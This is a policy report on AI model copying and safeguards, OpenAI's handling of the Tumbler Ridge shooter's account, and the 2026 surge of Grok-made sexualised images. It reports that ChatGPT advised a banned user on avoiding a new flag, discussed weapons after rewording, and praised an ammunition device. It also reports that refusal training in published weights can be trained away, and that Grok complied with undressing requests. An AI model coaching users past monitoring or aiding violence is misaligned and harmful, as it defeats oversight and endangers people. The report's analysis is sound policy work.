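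CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from a piece of data, as technology firms already do with terrorist material. If two developers found matching codes, they would know they faced the same campaign without showing each other any prompts. But an ordinary hash changes completely when someone alters a single word, so this would work better for payment details than for prompts that a copier keeps rewording. CNAS suggests exchanging the hashes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but xAI wasn't a member in June.

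### One side's evidence

Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately respond either, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*.

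The Chinese government has responded on the companies' behalf. When the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). The commerce ministry later said the wider accusations had "no factual or legal basis". In the state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who sees the claims as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

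Outsiders can't inspect the payment records and request details behind Anthropic's attributions. Mistakes are more likely when companies share resellers, and Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The American agencies' advisory offers some support, since it names five of the seven companies Anthropic named and adds StepFun. But the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the developers, so it isn't clear how independent their findings are.

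Anthropic is also protecting its business. Copies could undercut its prices as it prepares to sell shares to the public. It also used the February disclosures to argue again for keeping advanced chips from China. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, which it defends as fair use. A company that trains on other people's work without permission has a weak case for calling it theft when others do the same. This criticism doesn't apply to the use of stolen cards and keys, which harms people outside the dispute.

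It is also uncertain how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Toner said in April that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and pointed to their own inventiveness. CNAS favours sanctions but concedes that measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data.

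CNAS bases its argument on volume instead. It cites an estimate that the February exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 6.4 billion that one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 model is thought to have used. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of those exchanges. If all the exchanges were of similar length, its share was 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than that training stage used, so the comparison is much weaker for DeepSeek than for MiniMax.

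### What leaves with the model

Anthropic also argues against copying on safety grounds. In February it said copied models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards, and in September it went further and said the safeguards do not transfer. This is clearly true of classifiers, monitoring and bans, which are separate from the model and can't be copied by collecting its answers. It is less clear for refusals, because a copy could learn to refuse if its training data included Claude's refusals, although the copier can leave them out.

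A developer that copies a model can also train the copy to behave quite differently from the original. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned that copying can remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

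Copying a model may transfer its dangerous knowledge more easily than its safeguards. Anthropic says its experiments show that copying a model's general reasoning can improve the copy's abilities in biology and hacking, even when the saved exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic gives no figures, so other researchers can't yet judge how large the effect is.

The same protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published the weights of some of their models. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can then run the model privately.

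| Protection | Copy trained on the answers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Survives only if the copier keeps refusals in the data | Comes with the model, but further training can remove it |
| Classifiers | Absent unless the new operator builds its own | The developer can supply one, but the user can leave it off |
| Monitoring, bans and identity checks | Absent | Absent when the user runs the model privately |
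| Repairs after a bounty report | Don't reach the copy | Reach only people who download a new version |

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, so anyone who has them can adjust them again by training the model on examples in which it complies. This usually takes far less work than the original training. A cloud company that hosts the model can add its own classifier and ban abusers, and many users will never look for an unguarded version. But a determined user can switch to another host or run the model on a private machine.

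When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to a jailbreak report with a fix that applies to every user the same day. Once the weights are public, the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the old one, which abusers have good reason to keep.

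## A banned user and the decision not to call police: Tumbler Ridge

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can have staff read what users write, and must then decide how to respond to what they find. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for violent content and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the same user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and 11-year-old half-brother, five pupils at the local secondary school and an educational assistant. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

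OpenAI's automated system had identified the attacker eight months before the attack. The argument since then has been about how employees responded, and how often anyone could expect them to get such a decision right.

### The ban in June 2025

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the user's account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

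Mother Jones (2026), drawing on an earlier Wall Street Journal report, reports that a group of OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police before the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The RCMP, Canada's federal police, confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack.

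The user opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. One person with one new account leaves far fewer patterns to compare than the networks in the distillation cases did.

### Who made the decision

The people suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

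On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school during the attack filed lawsuits making a further allegation, that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the safety staff (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads the team, which handles public relations and public policy. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges that Lehane or somebody under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it. She makes the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that she believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

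Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part in their work. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say who made the decision. The plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents about it (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Those documents could show who made it.

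The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the reviewers applied the threshold as written and found that the case did not meet it, the threshold was probably too high. If they thought the case met the threshold and somebody senior overruled them, a better threshold would have made no difference. OpenAI would instead need a rule about who can reject a referral, and on what grounds.

### What ChatGPT reportedly answered

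In September, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) gave the first public description of the conversations. On her second account, the user reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban. It explained why OpenAI might have flagged her and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. She kept discussing weapons and mass violence over the next eight months. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but she could often get an answer by repeating or rewording the request.

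A second article in November described ChatGPT praising an ammunition device the user had made and later suggesting improvements, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

The Canadian Press's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the September article doesn't disclose its sources. Mark Follman, who wrote the September article, told Vennavally-Rao (*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026) that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including one about whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

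| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 without a referral | OpenAI | Confirmed |
| Employees debated whether to tell the police | The Wall Street Journal | Says it considered a referral |
| Two reviewers found a credible threat and recommended a referral | Plaintiffs | Says the case did not meet its threshold |
| The global affairs team overruled the safety staff | Plaintiffs, on information and belief | Denies that Lehane or public relations played a part |
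| ChatGPT advised the user on how to avoid another flag | Mother Jones, from chat records and unnamed sources | Did not answer questions |

If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT's refusal training failed badly. A model that refused consistently would not have coached a banned user or discussed weapons with her for months. Better training might have changed what she got from ChatGPT, and perhaps her state of mind.

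A refusal alone could not have warned anyone, because nothing more happens unless another system records it and a person follows up. When a user keeps rewording refused requests about violence, the pattern is useful evidence for the developer, but only if someone looks at the account as a whole.

### The old threshold and the new one

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has changed how it decides on referrals. A referral still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the criteria are now "more flexible" and allow for a user who may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

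That last statement offers limited reassurance, because a company can always lower a threshold far enough to include one account whose owner it now knows to be a killer. O'Leary doesn't say how many other accounts the company would refer to police under the new criteria, which would be more useful to know.

The new criteria may also not address the main difficulty in this case. According to Mother Jones, the user had discussed a shooting at a real shopping mall on her first account and later claimed that the scenario wasn't real. If so, she had already named a target, and the reviewers mainly had to decide whether she meant it. Experts might help with that more than a flexible list of criteria would.

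O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun consulting experts about the criteria "several months ago", so this work had probably started before the attack. New criteria can also be applied to old decisions. If OpenAI had reviewed the violent accounts it banned in 2025, it might have found this one in time. In March, Solomon asked for such a review. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

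OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use. Solomon complained that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

Nobody can say with confidence that a referral would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's lawyers point out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, so a referral would not have told police where she would attack. It could still have led officers to visit her and check for weapons, and local police could have combined the warning with anything they already knew about her.

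### Ten thousand false alarms for each real case

The warning in this account is obvious now, but the reviewers met it among a great many others. An example with invented rates gives some idea of the difficulty. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that one in 10 million is planning an attack, which makes 120 people. An automated flag catches 99% of them and wrongly marks only 0.1% of everyone else. It would be remarkable to judge people's intentions that accurately from what they type. Even so, the flag marks

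120 × 0.99 ≈ 119 people who are planning an attack, and

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000 people who are not.

That is about 10,000 false positives for each real case.

A flagged user is still nearly a thousand times more likely to be planning an attack than a user picked at random, with a chance of about one in 10,000 compared with one in 10 million. But no police force would want a list on which 9,999 names out of 10,000 are wrong, so human reviewers have to narrow it down. If they recognise 90% of the real cases, they refer 107 people who are planning an attack. The number of needless referrals depends on how often they mistake a harmless user for an attacker.

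| Share of harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer by mistake | Needless referrals | Needless referrals for each real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | about 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | about 11 |
| 0.01% | 120 | about 1 |

Reviewers who recognised nine out of ten real cases could refer no more than about one in 11,000 of the harmless users whose accounts they read if needless referrals were not to outnumber justified ones. They could meet either target alone by referring everybody or nobody, but meeting both is extremely hard when the evidence is a stranger's chat history.

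The volume of work is a smaller problem. At ten minutes an account, 1.2 million reviews would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 people who each review for 1,600 hours. A company with 1.2 billion users could afford to hire them. But ten minutes may not be enough. The British Columbian government and the local school district say that the shooter's full history contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than three weeks of full-time work to read it. Reviewers must therefore rely on extracts, which may leave out the details that distinguish a violent story from a plan.

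The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If one user in a million were planning an attack, there would be about 1,000 false positives for each real case instead of 10,000. The example also assumes that everyone who plans an attack reveals something about it to the chatbot, but some wouldn't.

The base rate is a good reason not to report every flagged user, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because people had already read the account and debated calling the police. The relevant rate was then the one for accounts that trained reviewers want to refer, which could be one in ten or one in a thousand. OpenAI could estimate it by asking the police what became of its past referrals. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals, and this estimate would be a good place to start.

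### What a needless referral costs

A police visit can badly frighten an innocent person and may leave a record. It is most dangerous for people who are suicidal, confused or legally armed. A flag for violence would pick out some harmless users, including crime novelists, people who have been attacked and teenagers who say outrageous things. Some other flagged users urgently need help but are a danger only to themselves.

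Whether these costs outweigh the benefits depends on facts that are hard to establish. Take the first row of the table, with 107 real cases and 12,000 needless referrals. Suppose that one planner in 20 would have gone through with an attack and that a police visit stops a third of those:

107 × 1/20 × 1/3 ≈ 2 attacks prevented.

If one needless visit in 2,000 causes a serious injury, the same policy also causes six injuries. Many people would accept that trade-off, since a single attack can kill eight. But all three rates are guesses, and the policy looks much worse if visits rarely change a planner's mind or if one needless visit in 200 causes a serious injury. If reviewers are ten times more accurate, as in the second row, the expected number of injuries falls below one and the case for referring people becomes much stronger. Improving review may therefore do more good than lowering the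 threshold.

Monitoring has drawbacks even when nobody calls the police. In the example, the company scans the conversations of 1.2 billion people, and its staff read those of 1.2 million, to find 119. Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. If they learn that an employee might read their words and send police to their home, some will stop, and those with violent or suicidal thoughts have the most reason to. Some may move to a model on their own computer, where no developer can see warning signs.

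This seems to me more a reason to restrict how the monitoring works than to give it up. A developer can limit which staff see a conversation, show them only the parts they need and delete the record of a flag that a reviewer dismisses.

OpenAI can do several things short of calling the police, such as directing a user to a local crisis service, and O'Leary promised more of this. The ban in June 2025 was a poor compromise. It took ChatGPT away from the user only briefly, and it left OpenAI unable to monitor someone it had just judged too dangerous to keep as a customer. A company that bans someone for discussing violence but decides against a police referral should at least watch closely for that person's return.

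### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, seven families filed suits in California, and Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports.

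Eby later accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own lawsuit in California, accusing OpenAI of designing an unsafe product and negligently failing to warn the police. It wants the company to pay for a new school.

On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to Infobae, they argue that the American constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot, and that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is an online service. They also say the shooter's use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, presumably to suggest that ChatGPT had little influence on her by the time of the attack.

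They also deny that they had any duty to warn the police. One victim's husband had invoked California's requirement that psychotherapists protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) also covers this argument.

A therapist is an imperfect comparison for OpenAI. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge threats and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, so a duty to act on a threat is manageable. OpenAI can't know hundreds of millions of users that well, but the plaintiffs' case doesn't require it to. They say OpenAI's own investigators had read this user's conversations and recognised the danger. If so, the company's position was by then much closer to a therapist's.

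The court has not ruled on any of this, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chat records secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the American Stored Communications Act. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and that British Columbia had opposed it.

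Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Corley did not rule that the law doesn't apply, but the finding should worry users who assume that the law protects their chats.

Corley set 8 December for the release of the complaints without most of their redactions, though OpenAI may still black out instructions for making weapons. The two sides have longer to agree on what to remove from the complete chat records. Once the chat records are public, readers will be able to check much of what Mother Jones reported, but they may not learn how OpenAI's staff reached their decision, because that information is in the company's internal documents. On 17 December, Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

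British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will consider the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In September, the provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over records of the shooter's conversations. The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal data to produce its answers.

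### Whether reporting should be compulsory

OpenAI set its own threshold for violence referrals and can change it at any time. By contrast, US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the clearing house NCMEC once they become aware of it, though it doesn't require them to search for it.

A similar duty for violence would be harder to write. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, and a trained reviewer can usually recognise it. Most writing about violence is legal, and the reviewer has to predict what its author will do. Reports of abuse material also go first to a specialist organisation, which can examine them before the police act. O'Leary's description of violence referrals includes no such organisation between OpenAI and the police.

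Canadian politicians began pressing for legislation within weeks of the attack. Justice minister Sean Fraser threatened a new law if OpenAI did not change its approach quickly. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to include chatbots in its planned law on harmful online content. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has lobbied Ottawa for rules on online harms and AI.

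In November, Niki Sharma, the province's departing attorney general, was still calling for changes to the Criminal Code. Her party had just lost an election, and she asked the incoming Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue both the push for those changes and the lawsuit.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He sees Tumbler Ridge as a warning about letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

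The effects of a reporting duty would depend heavily on what triggered it. If the law punished companies only for cases they missed, they would protect themselves by reporting almost every flag, and the police would get something like the list of 1.2 million names. A narrower law could require companies to refer a case to the police whenever trained reviewers conclude that a threat is credible, and forbid executives from overruling them for commercial or political reasons. If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, such a law would have required OpenAI to call the RCMP in June 2025.

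But a duty that begins when reviewers reach a conclusion also gives a company a reason to employ fewer reviewers or have them read less. To prevent this, the law would have to set a minimum standard for reviews and let outside auditors examine a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed. The auditors would also have to read private conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong.

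## Protections added after public harm: Grok's sexualised images, 2026

At the turn of 2026, anyone on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter it. Many users asked it to show the person in less clothing, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Anyone could therefore see the abuse, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI's staff had to read private conversations to find a dangerous user. X restricted the feature only after millions of images had appeared.

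### How the images spread

Requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The European research group collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. X launched a new editing feature on 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times the 311,762 made in the previous nine days.

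The newspaper ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. Its deliberately cautious estimate was that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. CCDH applied these shares to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and more than 23,000 showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

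CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. Its figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Anyone labelling such images also has to guess ages from appearance.

CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or establish who had consented, so the three million may include consensual images. Even if nine in ten were jokes between friends, that would leave 300,000 from eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though those were generally more explicit than a bikini picture.

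### The restrictions and their effect

X first responded by warning users. It later restricted what Grok's account on X would do, and researchers and journalists tested the restrictions.

| Date in January 2026 | Response | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as those who upload it | The flood continued for days |
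| 8–9 | Only paying users can make images through Grok's account on X | Far fewer images, nearly all of them now from verified users |
| 14–15 | Grok's account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| 20 | No matching limit on Grok's own app and website | People could still make sexualised images of individuals there |

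Before the paid-only limit, verified users had made 22% of the images, and they could have continued at the same rate after it. The limit also gave users a reason to subscribe. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction without removing the capability.

By 13–14 January, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates X's announcement of the clothing rule to 14 January, so most of the fall came before the announcement. X may have tightened its filters earlier without saying so, or the paying users may have requested different kinds of images.

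None of these limits removed images already online. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that images remained available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

Abuse through Grok's website continued for longer. After an NBC report in April, X's safety team said it prohibited people from using its tools to undress real people. WIRED later found sexualised videos of famous women on Grok.com, and the videos disappeared shortly afterwards, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In both cases, reporters did checks that a developer's own staff should do after a repair.

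Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. The European Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access to data.

### A feature that anyone could use on a stranger

Grok usually refused to produce nudity but complied when users asked for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Users therefore didn't need a jailbreak. AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough, and argued that xAI could have foreseen the misuse.

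Better refusal training would have prevented many of these images, but a model can't tell whether the person in a photo has agreed to an edit. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit and a stranger who wants to see her in one may send the same photo and prompt. The model can refuse both, which is roughly the rule X adopted. Honest users lose fairly little under that rule, but someone still has to decide which clothes count as revealing, as the leotards showed.

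Limiting the feature can avoid much of this judgement. AI Forensics found that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts. X could have let users edit only pictures they had posted themselves. An abuser could still have saved a stranger's photograph and posted it, but this would have taken more effort and left a record on their own account. X could also have let people opt out of having their photographs edited, or capped the number of edits per account.

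Sending the results privately would have kept Grok from publishing them to a victim's followers. Grok could still have created the images, though, and the private material on its website was often far more explicit. Private results would therefore have worked best alongside another limit.

None of these measures required a new model, but all of them would have made the feature less popular. On 6 January, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, but did not mention the images. The Independent reports that Grok rose to sixth place among free apps in Apple's US App Store. Former employees say Musk had pushed for sexual features to attract users. If they are right, xAI's leaders wanted a permissive product, and training the model to refuse more would have worked against their aim.

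### Who could have stopped it

A red team would have found the problem within minutes by asking Grok to put a stranger in a bikini, but it may only have confirmed what people at X already knew. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people familiar with the matter who said X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. On their account, the process failed after the risk was reported, when managers had to decide what to do about it.

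Abuse reports came too late to protect the people who made them. One woman publicly demanded on 5 January that an image of her be deleted, but others could already see it. There were also too many images to review individually. CCDH's estimate works out to about 190 sexualised images a minute, so if reviewing each took 30 seconds, X would have needed 95 reviewers working at all times. The reports would have been more useful as a warning about the feature. When thousands of people complain about one feature in the same week, staff should investigate the feature before they investigate individual users.

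The greatest benefit would have come from someone with the authority to switch the feature off. The New York Times estimate averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, the third day of the surge. If X had suspended editing that night, and if the images were spread evenly over the nine days, it would have prevented

6 × 200,000 = 1.2 million

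of the 1.8 million. A suspension doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first, and the company can reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false.

xAI said nothing for days. News outlets quoted an apology from Grok, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok had generated it at a user's request. The apology's promise that xAI was reviewing the matter therefore did not come from the company.

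### Two or three people

For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three members, according to insiders who spoke to The Washington Post. Competitors such as OpenAI had several dozen people working on safety, according to heise online's *Media report*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts the size of xAI's team with Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The comparison is a little unfair because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as the building of cyberweapons, and X had its own safety teams. The xAI team might not have been responsible for image abuse at all.

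It is less clear who was in charge of safety at the time. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February, too late to explain the events of January. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* says three safety leads left in the weeks before the surge without giving reasons, but it is a weak source for such an important claim.

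*xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, published by The Decoder, reports that a former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. Musk describes some of the departures as part of a restructuring to speed up the company's work. He has said he knows of no naked images of minors made by Grok. This doesn't contradict CCDH's count, which covered sexualised images, including those of children in bikinis. xAI has tried to hire more safety staff, which suggests it thought it had too few.

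One case can't establish that thin staffing caused the harm. Small teams that launch an image editor without trouble don't make the news, so a fair test would compare many launches. Larger teams have failed too. OpenAI staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and still did not warn the police, and Anthropic's tests broke into real organisations. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, which is consistent with weak safeguards at xAI but doesn't show that staffing was the reason.

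A former employee says Musk regards safeguards as censorship. That attitude may explain both the small safety staff and the release of permissive features. If managers ignored repeated warnings, they might also have ignored a team of thirty. The evidence points more strongly to a lack of authority than to a lack of people, although it comes largely from former employees who may have grievances. Staff numbers probably mattered more once the surge began, since two or three people can hardly monitor a product day and night over New Year.

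### Regulators

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI two days later. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation, while the US federal government took little action, according to Branch (2026) in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*.

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, which left only X under investigation. Ofcom also planned an audit in February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled.

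Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the latest step, on 14 October, when the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography that X's age checks should have blocked, a separate problem that X fixed at once. It had not yet reached even a provisional finding on the Grok images. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

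The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a report before releasing them, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle says none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A written assessment doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it would have forced someone to take responsibility for a decision that nobody at X has publicly explained. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the case as still undecided.

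Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems intended for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. A duty to report abuse to the police, like the one Canadian politicians want for violent threats, would have added little in Grok's case because the images were already public.

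Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce the old ones. That is a good objection for X itself, but AI Forensics pointed out in January that the older law did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where the most explicit material appeared. The new ban should cover both. Its effect will depend largely on what regulators accept as "reasonable". A lenient regulator might accept a filter that blocks the word "bikini", while a stricter one could ask why users could edit a stranger's photograph at all.
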